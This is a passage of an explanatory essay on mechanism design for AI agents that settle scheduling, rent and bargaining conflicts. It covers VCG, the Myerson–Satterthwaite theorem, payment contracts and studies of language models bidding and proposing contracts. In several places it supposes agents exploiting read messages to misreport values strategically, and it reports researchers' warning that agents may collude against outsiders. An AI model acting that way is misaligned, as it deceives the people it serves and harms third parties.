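Myerson (2007) gives an example in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each person's two possible values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, proposes the price halfway between the two reports.

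Suppose the object is worth nothing to the owner. If he admits it, he sells for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, and makes $30 on average. If he claims it is worth $80, he can sell only to the $100 buyer, but he gets $90 and makes $45 on average. The $100 buyer has the same reason to claim that her value is $20. If they both lie, they miss the most valuable trade.

Myerson's remedy makes lying riskier. When one person claims the value that favours them and the other does not, the mediator recommends a trade only five times out of six, at $80 if the owner made the claim and $20 if the buyer did. An owner who values the object at nothing then makes $33.33 on average whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. But even with honest reports, one negotiation in twelve ends without a trade that would have helped both people.

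An AI mediator could easily undermine this rule by being too helpful and trying again whenever a recommendation fails, since lying would then carry no risk. It also has to collect the two reports separately, because an owner who knew that the buyer had already admitted to $100 would make $66.67 on average by lying and only $50 by telling the truth.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The best-known incentive-compatible rule is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. It chooses the outcome with the largest total reported value. In its usual form, it then charges each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else.

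Suppose nobody has booked Friday. Ana gets the slot and pays €60, the value Ben would have got from it if she weren't there. Ben pays nothing, because Ana would get the slot even without him.

Ana can't lower her price by lying, because it depends only on Ben's report. If she reports €70, she still pays €60. If she reports €50, she loses the slot and misses a gain of €30. Ben can't gain by lying either. He could win by reporting €95, but he would then pay €90 for a slot worth €60 to him.

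Ana's €60 can't go back to her or Ben. If the workshop returned half of it to each of them, Ben would receive €30 for losing, and he could raise that to €44.50 by reporting €89. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains that sharing the surplus removes the reason to be honest, while wasting it is inefficient. The workshop could keep the money as ordinary income, but then Ben would get no compensation.

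If Ben has the booking, the group has too little money instead of too much. The computer scientist Nisan explains that in a sale between two people, VCG charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. Ana therefore pays €60, Ben receives €90, and someone else must provide the missing €30. The shortfall arises because Ana and Ben each gain €30 from a trade that creates only €30 in total.

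If the deployer covers the difference, Ana and Ben can also collude against it. If Ana reports €500 and Ben reports €0, she pays nothing, he receives €500, and they can split the money afterwards. The rule also compromises Ben's privacy, because Ana learns from her price exactly how little he would have accepted.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In general, no formula can remove the missing €30. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when an owner and a possible buyer each know only their own value for an object, no rule can combine incentive compatibility, voluntary participation and budget balance with a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the owner does. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that their possible ranges overlap and that any value within each range can occur.

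To see why, suppose that each value is equally likely to be any figure from €0 to €100. Ben's minimum is €60, but he could pretend that it is €61. He would lose a sale only if Ana's value fell between €60 and €61, and he would have gained almost nothing from that sale. In every other sale, he would get the same price as a seller whose minimum really is €61, but he would gain €1 more because what he gives up is worth €1 less to him.

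An honest Ben must therefore earn more than a €61 seller, who must earn more than a €62 seller, and so on up to €100. These steps add up to an average of €8 for Ben, the whole average gain from trading with him. By the same reasoning, Ana, at €90, must earn an average of €40.50, the whole average gain from trading with her. To keep both of them honest, the rule has to give each of them the entire gain, so together they must receive twice what trade creates on average. Over all possible values, efficient trade creates an average gain of €16.67 per negotiation and needs an outside subsidy of at least that much.

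The theorem sometimes doesn't apply to an agent's case because one of its assumptions fails. If everyone knows that Friday is worth at least €70 to Ana and at most €65 to Ben, a fixed price of €67 always works. The original proof also assumes that the value of money to people doesn't depend on how much they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can be possible when it does.

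### How many trades strategic bargaining loses

In a double auction, Ana and Ben each write down a price without seeing the other's. If hers is at least as high as his, they trade at the price halfway between them. Ben has a reason to ask for more than the least he would accept, and Ana has a reason to offer less than the most she would pay.

With values spread evenly from €0 to €100, this auction has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither person can improve on alone. In this equilibrium, over the range where trade is possible, Ben asks for two-thirds of his minimum plus €25, and Ana offers two-thirds of her value plus €8.33. If his minimum is €60 and her value is €90, he asks for €65, she offers €68.33, and they trade at €66.67. If his minimum were €70, he would ask for €71.67 and they would not trade, even though trading would produce a gain of €20. They trade only if her value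 exceeds his minimum by at least €25.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary rule without a subsidy can create a larger average gain in this case. The table compares the auction with other ways to trade, using the same spread of values.

| Rule | When they trade | Worthwhile trades made | Share of the possible gain | Ana at €90, Ben at €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Ana's value is higher | 100% | 100% | Trade |
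| Double auction | Ana's value is at least €25 higher | 56% | 84% | Trade at €66.67 |
| One final offer from Ben | Ana's value is at least halfway between Ben's minimum and €100 | 50% | 75% | Trade at €80 |
| Fixed price of €50 | Ben would accept €50 and Ana would pay it | 50% | 75% | No trade |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | Ana's value is at least €50 higher | 25% | 50%, including the broker's profit | No trade |

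The double auction loses almost half of the worthwhile trades but only about a sixth of the gain, because the trades it loses are the least valuable. The broker buys from Ben, sells to Ana and keeps the difference. It does much worse because it gives up many good trades to earn more on the rest. A deployer whose agent earns money this way has the same reason to block trades.

Real bargaining may not match the formulas. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the double auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and in some of them nobody gains anything. If Ben always asks for €100 because he expects Ana to offer nothing, and she offers nothing because she expects him to ask for €100, neither can do better by changing only their own figure.

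A fixed price is more predictable. If the agent takes it from recent sales, neither Ana nor Ben can influence it, so each does best to say truthfully whether they accept. The economists Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that fixed prices are essentially the only voluntary, budget-balanced rules for two traders that make honesty best whatever the other trader does. The Friday trade fails at €50 but succeeds at the going rate of €68. This is another reason to use the going rate for small trades.

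### Agreeing to the rule before knowing the stakes

The expected-payment rule meets every requirement except voluntary participation. *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, proposes paying each person the benefit that their report would bring to the others on average, and collecting the money from the others. The payments always sum to zero, and each person does best on average by reporting honestly if the others do too.

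Suppose again that values range evenly from €0 to €100. If Ana reports €90, Ben gets the slot only when his own value is higher, so his benefit averages €9.50 across all his possible values. If Ben reports €60, Ana's benefit averages €32 by the same calculation. Ana therefore receives €9.50 and pays €32, so she pays Ben €22.50 net. In general, she pays him (*v*² − *w*²) / 200, where *v* is her report and *w* is his. If the result is negative, he pays her.

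This is attractive if nobody has booked Friday. Ana pays Ben €22.50 for the slot, and no money leaves the group. But if Ben has the booking, he would give up something worth €60 for €22.50, so he will refuse to take part.

Ben might agree if the workshop asked him earlier. Say he and Ana join the scheme in January, before either knows which Fridays will matter, and she pays him an extra €25 for each Friday that he has booked. Each of them then gains an average of €8.33 per Friday compared with never trading. On the Friday worth €60 to him, Ben receives €47.50 and loses €12.50, but he gave up the right to refuse when he joined. A workshop that uses such a rule should explain this to members when they join, because Ben will not feel that he is agreeing to anything when the slot moves in June.

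The rule also depends on what people believe about one another. The simplest version assumes that Ana can learn nothing about Ben's value from her own. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call that assumption very restrictive and prove that a suitable rule exists under a weaker assumption. An exam or a craft fair may make everyone in a workshop want the same Friday, so a member who needs the slot badly has reason to think others do too. An agent that ignores this would calculate the wrong payments and could make lying worthwhile again.

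### Sharing the slot from the start

The theorem applies when one party owns the object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) found in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that joint owners can sometimes avoid this problem. If their values are independent and come from the same distribution, partners with equal shares can always pass the object to whoever values it most, without a subsidy and without making anyone expect to lose.

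Someone who owns the whole slot can only sell, so he always has a reason to exaggerate how much it is worth to him. A half-owner like Ben may end up buying or selling. If he exaggerates, he gets more when he sells but risks paying too much when he buys, so the temptations to overstate and understate partly cancel.

A simple auction is enough for equal partners. Ana and Ben submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the slot and pays the other person half the average of the two bids. If each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100, each does best to bid two-thirds of their value plus €16.67. Ana bids €76.67 and Ben €56.67, so she pays him €33.33. Compared with getting half of what Friday is worth to each of them, Ana is €11.67 better off and Ben €3.33. Neither bids their true value, but both adjust their bids by the same formula, so the person with the higher value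 still wins.

Shares don't have to be exactly equal. With two partners and evenly spread values, this auction works if neither owns more than 57.7%. A more complicated bidding game, in which the larger owner receives a payment first, works for shares up to 79%.

Cramton and colleagues use this result to criticise lotteries, which give the whole object to one person, who may then fail to sell it to someone who wants it more. They also find a flaw in a common partnership contract, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. If Ben values the slot at €60 but names €55, hoping to buy it cheaply, and Ana values it at €57, she will buy it even though he wants it more.

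A workshop could therefore treat unbooked Fridays as the joint property of everyone who asks for them. It should not treat Ben's existing booking this way, because that would take half of his slot without paying him. Equal shares may also fail if one person knows something that affects what the slot is worth to both. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys such cases and finds that differences in what the partners know become a major obstacle. If Ben has heard that the lathe will be out of service on Friday, his low bid reflects a fact that Ana would want to know before bidding.

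### What happens in larger groups

More buyers and sellers make it harder for anyone to gain by misstating their value. If six people want one Friday each and six others have one to sell, a seller who asks for too much will probably lose the sale to another seller. Cramton and colleagues report that, in the evenly spread case, earlier work found that a market of this size achieves 99.31% of the possible gain. A workshop where many people buy and sell bookings can therefore mostly ignore the theorem.

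The opposite happens when a group must agree on something that everyone will share. If Nadia's building needs soundproofing that would help twenty neighbours, each of them can claim not to care and hope the others will pay. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, when contributions are voluntary and everyone has to agree, the chance of funding such a project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows the project could make them all better off.

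The academy suggests that this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity. An agent that asks each of twenty neighbours for consent faces the same obstacle as the French villages. The neighbours could instead vote on the work and compensate anyone it would harm more than help.

### Rent division without envy

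Housemates have a similar problem to joint owners. They must decide who gets which room and how to divide the rent. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's room at that person's rent. Spliddit, a free website that computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University launched in 2014, calculated envy-free divisions. Each housemate entered values for all the rooms that added up to the total rent.

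Suppose Ana and Ben rent two rooms for €1,000 a month. Ana values the large room at €700 and the small one at €300, while Ben values them at €600 and €400. Ana should take the large room, because that gives a total value of €1,100 instead of €900. If she pays more than €700, she would rather have Ben's room and rent. If she pays less than €600, he would rather have hers. Any rent for the large room between €600 and €700 is envy-free.

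If Ana pays €600, she gets all of the €100 gain, and if she pays €700, Ben gets it all. To avoid such uneven splits, Gal and colleagues (2016), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, proposed choosing the envy-free division that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Here Ana pays €650 and Ben €350, so each gains €50.

They tested this idea by asking people who had used Spliddit about their own flats. The users rated the new method significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free division, and Spliddit adopted it in 2015. This is better evidence than a survey about imaginary flats, but the users had all chosen to let an algorithm divide their rent. The study did not compare the method's divisions with what the flatmates would have agreed by talking.

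The method is not incentive compatible. If Ben knows Ana's figures, he can report €690 for the large room and €310 for the small one. She then pays €695, and his gain rises from €50 to €95. If he goes too high and reports €720 for the large room, he gets it for €710 and loses €110. Housemates who don't know one another's figures may consider the lie too risky, but an agent that has read everyone's messages could calculate exactly how much to misreport.

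### Auctions for airline seats

Airlines sell more tickets than they have seats because some passengers don't turn up. When too many arrived, airlines used to leave some of them behind. In 1968 the economist Julian Simon proposed asking passengers how much they would accept to take a later flight and paying those who asked for the least. Regulators in the United States adopted a version of the idea in the late 1970s, and airlines there must now look for volunteers before they refuse anyone a seat.

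This is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete to accept the lowest price. Suppose an airline needs two seats, and five passengers would give theirs up for at least €120, €180, €250, €300 and €500. If the airline pays each volunteer what they ask, the passengers will all ask for more than their minimum. VCG avoids this by paying both volunteers €250, the lowest request that the airline turns down. The passenger with a minimum of €120 gains nothing by asking for €200, because she gets €250 anyway, and if she asks for €260, she keeps her seat and gets no payment.

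Airlines more often raise a public offer until enough people accept, or ask for bids at check-in. These methods find people who can wait, though passengers can sometimes gain by misstating the lowest payment they would accept. In 2016, the largest American airlines denied seats to about 434,000 volunteers and 40,600 people who had not volunteered, according to US government figures.

An auction fails if the payer stops raising its offer too early. In April 2017 United Airlines needed four seats for its crew and offered passengers up to $800. Too few accepted, so the airline chose people to remove, and security officers dragged one of them, David Dao, off the plane. United then raised its limit to $10,000. Large U.S. airlines involuntarily denied boarding to 0.62 of every 10,000 passengers in 2016 and 0.34 in 2017. Higher offers may have contributed to the drop, but some airlines also reduced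 overbooking.

The same method suits a workshop that has to cancel two of its eight Friday bookings because a machine is broken. Its agent could ask all eight members the least they would accept to give up their booking, then pay the two lowest bidders the third-lowest figure. The method needs enough bidders, because if only three members have bookings, the highest bidder can set the price for the other two. The workshop should therefore publish a maximum and say what it will do if nobody accepts.

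### When an agent estimates what people want

Under all these rules, people have to give a number, and many don't know theirs. Ben may be sure that he would give up his Friday for €70 but unsure whether he would for €55. An agent can help by asking him about such choices, or by learning from earlier conversations that he usually works on his own projects on Fridays and rarely has a deadline.

Early results are promising. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang et al., 2025) describes AI assistants that learn from conversation what bidders want in auctions with many items. The best design reached nearly efficient results with a fifth as many questions as a traditional method. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias et al., 2025), language models answered on students' behalf in university course allocation and improved its efficiency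 by up to 20%. Both studies used simulated participants, so they show that a model can turn a description into consistent values, but not that a real bidder or student would agree with those values.

An incentive-compatible rule gives Ben no reason to lie, but it doesn't correct his agent's mistakes. If Friday is worth €75 to him but his agent reports €60, the double auction could sell it for €66.67. The agent should therefore show him the price and ask him to confirm before the booking changes.

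The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies when the parties negotiate by conversation if Ben has his own representative. Ben's agent now holds his private information, and if it is instructed to get the best price, it has the same reason to exaggerate as he did. It may also exaggerate more skilfully. People often name an honest price because they are in a hurry or dislike haggling, while software can calculate the most profitable misstatement every time.

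A shared agent might do better if it could learn both values from records, because the theorem applies only to information that people can hide. But members will adapt once they know what the agent reads. If it treats calendar entries marked "urgent" as evidence of a high value, Ben will soon mark his Friday plans urgent even when they aren't. Records that people create for reasons unrelated to the agent are harder to fake, but using them raises the objection to taking advantage of people's secrets.

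One safeguard is to let a person's own data determine whether they trade but not the price they get. Fixed prices, VCG and the reverse auction for airline seats all work this way. If Ben's agent estimates his minimum at €60 and the going rate is €68, he receives €68. He would still receive €68 if the estimate were €30.

### Whether language models bid honestly

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two of Meta's Llama models in a VCG auction for a single item. Three AI bidders valued it at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the third bidder does best to bid exactly 90. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids that ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the item always went to the bidder that valued it most.

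Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that whether a rule produces honesty depends on the model. The smaller model's errors look more like imprecision than strategy, because its bids averaged less than one unit below the true value. The errors cost it nothing when the next-highest bid was 65. But if a rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth winning, and if a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss. A deployer that checks only who wins could miss these errors until the bids are close.

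Both models are small by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer ones. Shah and colleagues ran a wider range of auctions with language models in *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025). The models came closer to the theoretical predictions when the best strategy was obvious, such as in an auction where the price rises and each bidder only decides when to drop out. People also do better in such auctions.

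A deployer can often avoid relying on the model's judgement. If honesty is the best strategy, ordinary software can submit the value that Ana confirmed, and the model only has to help her work out that value. If the model chooses the bid, the deployer should test it against rival bids just above and just below its value, and repeat the test whenever the deployer changes models.

### Choosing a rule for each kind of conflict

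| Conflict | Suitable rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One owner and one buyer, with recent sales to compare | Fixed price at the going rate | Trades in which the rate is too low for the owner or too high for the buyer |
| One owner and one buyer, with no going rate | Sealed prices, with a trade halfway between them | Many trades with a small gain |
| Several people want a slot that nobody has booked | Equal shares and sealed bids, with the winner paying the others | Simplicity, and fairness to members who lack cash |
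| Many owners and many buyers | An exchange with public bids and offers | Very little of the gain |
| The provider must take back a few bookings | Reverse auction that pays every volunteer the lowest rejected request | The provider's money, especially if few people bid |
| Housemates divide rooms and a fixed rent | Envy-free division that helps the person who gains least | Protection against lies, if people know one another's figures |
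| The same members compete for slots again and again | Expected-payment rule that everyone accepts in advance | The right to refuse each time |
| Many neighbours share the benefit of one project | A vote, with compensation for anyone it harms | Each neighbour's veto |

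## Agreeing binding payments before anyone acts

Ana can pay for the Friday slot when the booking changes. But many conflicts concern what people will do later, such as whether Nadia's band will finish by ten next month. In these cases, an agent can propose a payment contract, which is a binding promise to pay according to what each party does. The parties accept it before they act.

A contract is simple when one person pays another. It is harder to work out when both people have something to do and both can make promises, because each promise affects what the other person should do and what they should promise in return.

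### Why matching promises look like a solution

Jackson and Wilkie analyse a game in which two people can each contribute to something they both use. Suppose Ana and Ben share a workbench, and each decides whether to clean it without seeing what the other does. The first cleaning is worth €4 to each of them, and a second is worth another €3 to each. Whoever cleans spends time and effort worth €5. Each cell shows Ana's gain, then Ben's.

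| | Ben cleans | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cleans | €2, €2 | −€1, €4 |
| Ana does not | €4, −€1 | €0, €0 |

Ana does better by not cleaning, whatever Ben does. If he cleans, she gets €4 instead of €2, and if he doesn't, she gets nothing instead of losing €1. Ben is in the same position, so neither cleans, although each would gain €2 if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

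Now suppose each promises to pay the other €2 for cleaning. If both clean, the payments cancel and each still gains €2. If only Ana cleans, she gains €1 instead of losing €1, and Ben's gain falls from €4 to €2. Each now does at least as well by cleaning as by not cleaning, whatever the other does. Ana can afford her promise because, without the payments, if both were cleaning and Ben stopped, she would lose €3 and he would gain only €2.

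Donors do something similar when they offer to match other people's gifts to a charity. Economists have studied matching as a remedy for such dilemmas since the 1970s, and it works if people can promise to pay only for what others do.

### How free promises undo each other

If people can promise whatever they like, then once Ben has promised Ana €2, she can do better by promising to pay him €1.10 each time anyone cleans the bench, including when she does it herself.

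| | Ben cleans | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cleans | €1.80, €2.20 | −€0.10, €3.10 |
| Ana does not | €2.90, €0.10 | €0, €0 |

Ana now does best by not cleaning, whatever Ben does. Ben can see this, so he cleans, because cleaning alone earns him €0.10 instead of nothing. Ana gains €2.90, so their combined gain is €3 instead of €4.

Her promise to pay if she cleans guarantees that she won't clean, so she will never have to keep it, however generous it looks. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a starker example, in which two drivers meet on a narrow road. If Ana gives way, she gains €1 and Ben gains €2. If Ben gives way, she gains €2 and he gains nothing. If neither does, each loses €10. It would be best overall for Ana to give way, but she can promise Ben €20 if she gives way and he drives on. Giving way would then be so expensive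 that she will certainly drive on, so Ben has to stop. An agent should therefore look closely at any promise to pay that depends on the payer's own conduct.

Jackson and Wilkie provide a test for whether free promises can work between two people. It starts from what each could get if only that person could make promises. With the bench, Ana could pay Ben just over €1 to clean, do nothing herself, and gain almost €3, and Ben could do the same to her. Neither has to settle for less, because each can cancel the other's promises by promising the same money back, then add a promise of their own. Since the two would need almost €6 between them and the bench produces at most €4, no stable pair of promises will get them both to clean.

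Slightly different numbers can reverse the result. Suppose each person gains €3 if both clean and €1 if neither does, while a person who cleans alone gains nothing and the other gains €4. Each could still get €3 by being the only one to make promises, but both cleaning now produces €6 in total, enough for both to get that much. Free promises also work when only one side's conduct harms the other. For example, a laundry can pay a steel mill to produce less smoke, since the laundry does nothing that the mill would want to pay it to change.

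These failures occur even when contracts cost nothing, everyone knows all the payoffs, and a court can observe what people did and enforce every promise, as Jackson and Wilkie assume. They also persist when people take turns making promises, as long as each person can respond to the other's latest one. Faster agents would therefore not solve the problem.

### Adding a third person

Promises are harder to cancel in a larger group. Suppose Ana promises to pay Ben €10 if she fails to clean. Ben can cancel this by promising to give the €10 back. But if she also promises Farah €10, Ben would have to give Ana €20 to cancel both promises and would receive only €10, so her commitment holds.

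Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more people, promises can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium of the original game. Ana and Ben can use this result by bringing in Farah, even if she never uses the bench. Her role is then like that of someone holding a deposit from each of them, which they lose if they don't clean.

But the good outcome isn't guaranteed, because every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium, including the one where nobody cleans. The result also assumes that people don't form alliances. If Ben and Farah act together, they can cancel Ana's promises as easily as Ben could in the two-person case.

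### Contracts that everyone must accept

A simpler fix is to make the payments depend on everyone's consent. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a scheme in which one party proposes a contract that takes effect only if all the others accept. If anyone refuses, they all play the original game without payments.

For the bench, Ana could propose that anyone who doesn't clean pays the other €2.50. If neither cleans, the payments cancel. If only Ben cleans, Ana's gain falls from €4 to €1.50, so she would do better to clean too and gain €2. Someone who cleans alone also gains €1.50, whereas they would gain nothing if neither cleaned. Both therefore clean, and neither pays. Both also have reason to sign, because without the contract they would gain nothing.

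Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without empty threats in such a game produces the largest possible total gain. The theorem covers games with many moves as well as single choices like this one. It assumes that everyone can observe the whole situation, that the contract can attach a payment to any action in any situation, and that only one party makes proposals.

This last condition gives the proposer a lot of power. Ana could add a €1.99 signing fee for Ben to pay. He would still gain one cent by accepting, and she would gain €3.99. In theory, the proposer takes the entire gain. If several parties can propose contracts, the best total is no longer guaranteed, because one party may use its proposal to strengthen its position before another's is considered. For small disputes, a neutral mediator or a published rule should therefore write the contract and set the split.

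The parties must also agree not to make other promises about the same conduct. Jackson and Wilkie warn that someone who has signed a joint contract may still gain by adding a promise that undoes part of it. A payment service can prevent this by refusing to register a second promise about the bench while the first contract is in force.

### Agents that learn to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts in five games, using groups of two, four and eight software agents that learn by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. In one game, the agents eat apples that grow only when a nearby river is clean, but cleaning the river earns no points. One agent can propose a contract that pays an agent for each piece of rubbish it removes, and the other agents fund the payment equally.

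Another game resembles compensation more closely. An ambulance approaches a point where two lanes merge, with slower cars ahead of it. It loses 100 points for every step until it gets through, while each car loses only one point per step. The cars have no reason to let it pass without payment, so under a contract the ambulance pays each car according to how far back that car stays.

Contracts produced larger totals than separate training in almost every setting. They also did better than gifts, where agents could hand over points at any time but could not commit in advance. Without a binding commitment, a selfish agent has no reason to pay once it has benefited, so the others have no reason to help it.

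Standard training often failed in the river game with four or eight agents, because the agents had to learn what a contract was worth while they were still learning how to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first training the agents under random contracts, then teaching them which ones to propose and accept. The improved method matched or beat a single controller running all the agents in nearly all the complex games. Contracts did worse than separate training in an apple-harvesting game with only two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

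The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents only chose the price. An agent in a real workshop would first have to work out that someone should pay for rubbish removal.

People can also share the results instead of pricing each action. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of their future gains people must hand over to one another before cooperation becomes the best choice for everyone. Ana and Ben would each have to pass on to the other 40% of whatever they gain or lose from the bench. If Ana then left the cleaning to Ben, she would keep 60% of her €4 and bear 40% of his €1 loss, leaving her with €2, which is no more than she would get by cleaning.

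One agreement of this kind can cover many actions nobody thought to list. It works for income that appears in an account, such as sales from a shared market stall. It would be hard to use for the bench, because neither of them can see how much the other enjoys having it clean. Willis and colleagues find that in some games the share people must give up doesn't grow with the size of the group, while in others a large group must share almost everything.

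### Building up promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues still allow one-sided promises but put a small cap on them in each round. Everyone announces how much money they will pay one another or throw away for each possible outcome. These promises become public and binding, and everyone votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes against continuing, no more promises are made, and people act under the existing ones.

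In the bench example, Ana and Ben could agree in rounds, each promising another 25 cents to a charity if they don't clean and the other does. After eight rounds, the penalty reaches €2. Leaving the work to the other then brings €4 minus the €2 penalty, which is no more than cleaning would bring.

If Ana tries a manipulative promise in the third round, Ben votes to stop. Because promises are capped at 25 cents, none is large enough to make cleaning alone worthwhile for him. He therefore leaves the bench dirty, and Ana gets nothing instead of €2.

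The same method can compensate someone who loses from a change. Suppose Ana would gain €10 if she and Ben both switched to a new booking system, but Ben would lose €3. If only one of them switches, both lose €2. With unlimited promises, Ana could commit to switching and pay Ben just over €1 to follow. He would accept because refusing would cost him €2 and following would cost him slightly less, but he would be worse off than if nobody had suggested a change. With a cap of €1 per round, she has to add to her promise for six rounds, until Ben gains €3 and she gains €4. If she stops early or tries to force him, they both keep the old system.

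Geffner and colleagues prove that a small enough cap can support any division of the largest possible total, provided everyone gets more than in the original equilibrium. That equilibrium must survive small changes in the payoffs, or one capped promise could remove the threat of returning to it. The proof also assumes that the number of choices is finite and that everyone knows the payoffs.

People may fail to reach a good agreement even when one is possible. Ana and Ben may want different divisions, and ending the talks after the first round can also be an equilibrium. The researchers suggest a default, such as an equal split, for people who haven't agreed on anything else. The number of rounds also grows as the cap shrinks, which is less of a problem when software negotiates than when Ana and Ben do it themselves.

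Geffner and colleagues mention a shortcut in which everyone votes at the end on whether to keep or cancel all the promises. They consider it unrealistic because it lets people cancel promises that were supposed to be binding. But a payment service could easily treat every promise as a draft until both parties confirm the full set. For two people, anything more complicated would be hard to justify.

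### How people respond to promised payments

Laboratory experiments suggest that promised payments help people cooperate but don't make cooperation certain. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), James Andreoni and Hal Varian had students play a prisoner's dilemma, first without payments and then with a stage in which each could offer to pay the other for cooperating. In theory, everyone should have offered enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the other player, and then cooperated, but cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to only about half.

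Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin tested a similar rule on three versions of the dilemma in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007). People cooperated 11% to 18% of the time without payments and 43% to 68% of the time with them. Both players were most likely to cooperate when they had promised each other identical amounts that were large enough to remove the temptation to defect. Cooperation also rose when the experimenters imposed the payments.

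An agent could use this finding by suggesting equal promises, even where unequal ones would also work. But these experiments did not test the manoeuvre that worried Jackson and Wilkie. Players could pay only for the other person's cooperation, and could not promise money to limit their own choices, the way Ana did when she offered to pay for her own cleaning.

### Language models that write their own contracts

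In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can design such contracts themselves. They used six model settings: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play every combination of opponents three times.

The models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another had three players who each decided whether to contribute to something shared. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with the other, who then decides whether to share the returns.

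A contract set a payment for each action, which the other players would fund or receive in equal parts. The agents agreed on one as follows:

1. Each agent proposed a contract.
2. Every agent voted for all the proposals it approved of, and the one with the most votes won. The software broke ties at random.
3. Each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all of them signed.
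4. The agents chose their actions, and the software made the payments.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with several other arrangements. One was mediation, in the wider, game-theoretic sense. Agents could let a third party choose their action by a published rule that depended on how many agents had delegated their choice. The table rescales the average points so that 0 is the score when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates.

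| Game | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Shared contribution | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Agents scored 0.59 when they played the same opponent repeatedly. When opponents changed, agents scored only 0.32 if they saw each opponent's past behaviour, and 0.23 if they also saw information about that opponent's earlier opponents. In a simulated population where models that earned more points became more common, the scores with contracts, mediation and repeated play all rose to 0.99 or higher, while the score without any mechanism fell to 0.02.

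The models wrote better contracts for some games than for others. In the contribution game, 94% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. The figure was lower in the prisoner's dilemma, at 81%, because the Qwen model's contracts made cooperation worthwhile only if the other player cooperated too. Claude's contracts had the same weakness in the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, 83% of Claude's proposals worked, compared with only 50% to 67% of the other models' proposals. One good proposal was often enough, since the agents could vote for it.

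Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. With contracts in the contribution game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everyone contributes. Claude's results varied widely over the three runs, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but Tewolde and colleagues noticed that Claude could be "overly nice" when it had a contract. A principal would want to know about this tendency before giving Claude a budget.

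Tewolde and colleagues added a fifth game, the stag hunt, as a check. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch smaller game alone. Nobody gains by letting down a partner who is going after the stag, so the players need only confidence in each other. Contracts were the least helpful mechanism here, averaging 4.33 points out of 5, compared with 4.79 for repeated play. GPT-4o and the Qwen model averaged only 3.53 with contracts, and the Qwen model did just as well with no mechanism. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. If Ana and Ben both want to clean the bench on the same evening, their agents should simply agree on a time.

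The researchers also warn that agents may collude, cooperating at the expense of outsiders. Their traveller's dilemma shows how easily this could happen, because cooperation in that game means two sellers both keep their prices high. This is scored as a success, and the game includes no customers.

### Separate agents and one shared agent

The models in CoopEval date from 2024 and 2025. Paliskara and colleagues have since tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max, in 77 scenarios where several users need the same limited resource. Their agents could not pay one another, so the experiment did not directly test contracts, but it shows other problems that can arise when everyone has their own agent.

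In each scenario, the researchers compared a single agent serving all the users to a team of separate agents that could exchange messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| What users shared | Measure | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of completed jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
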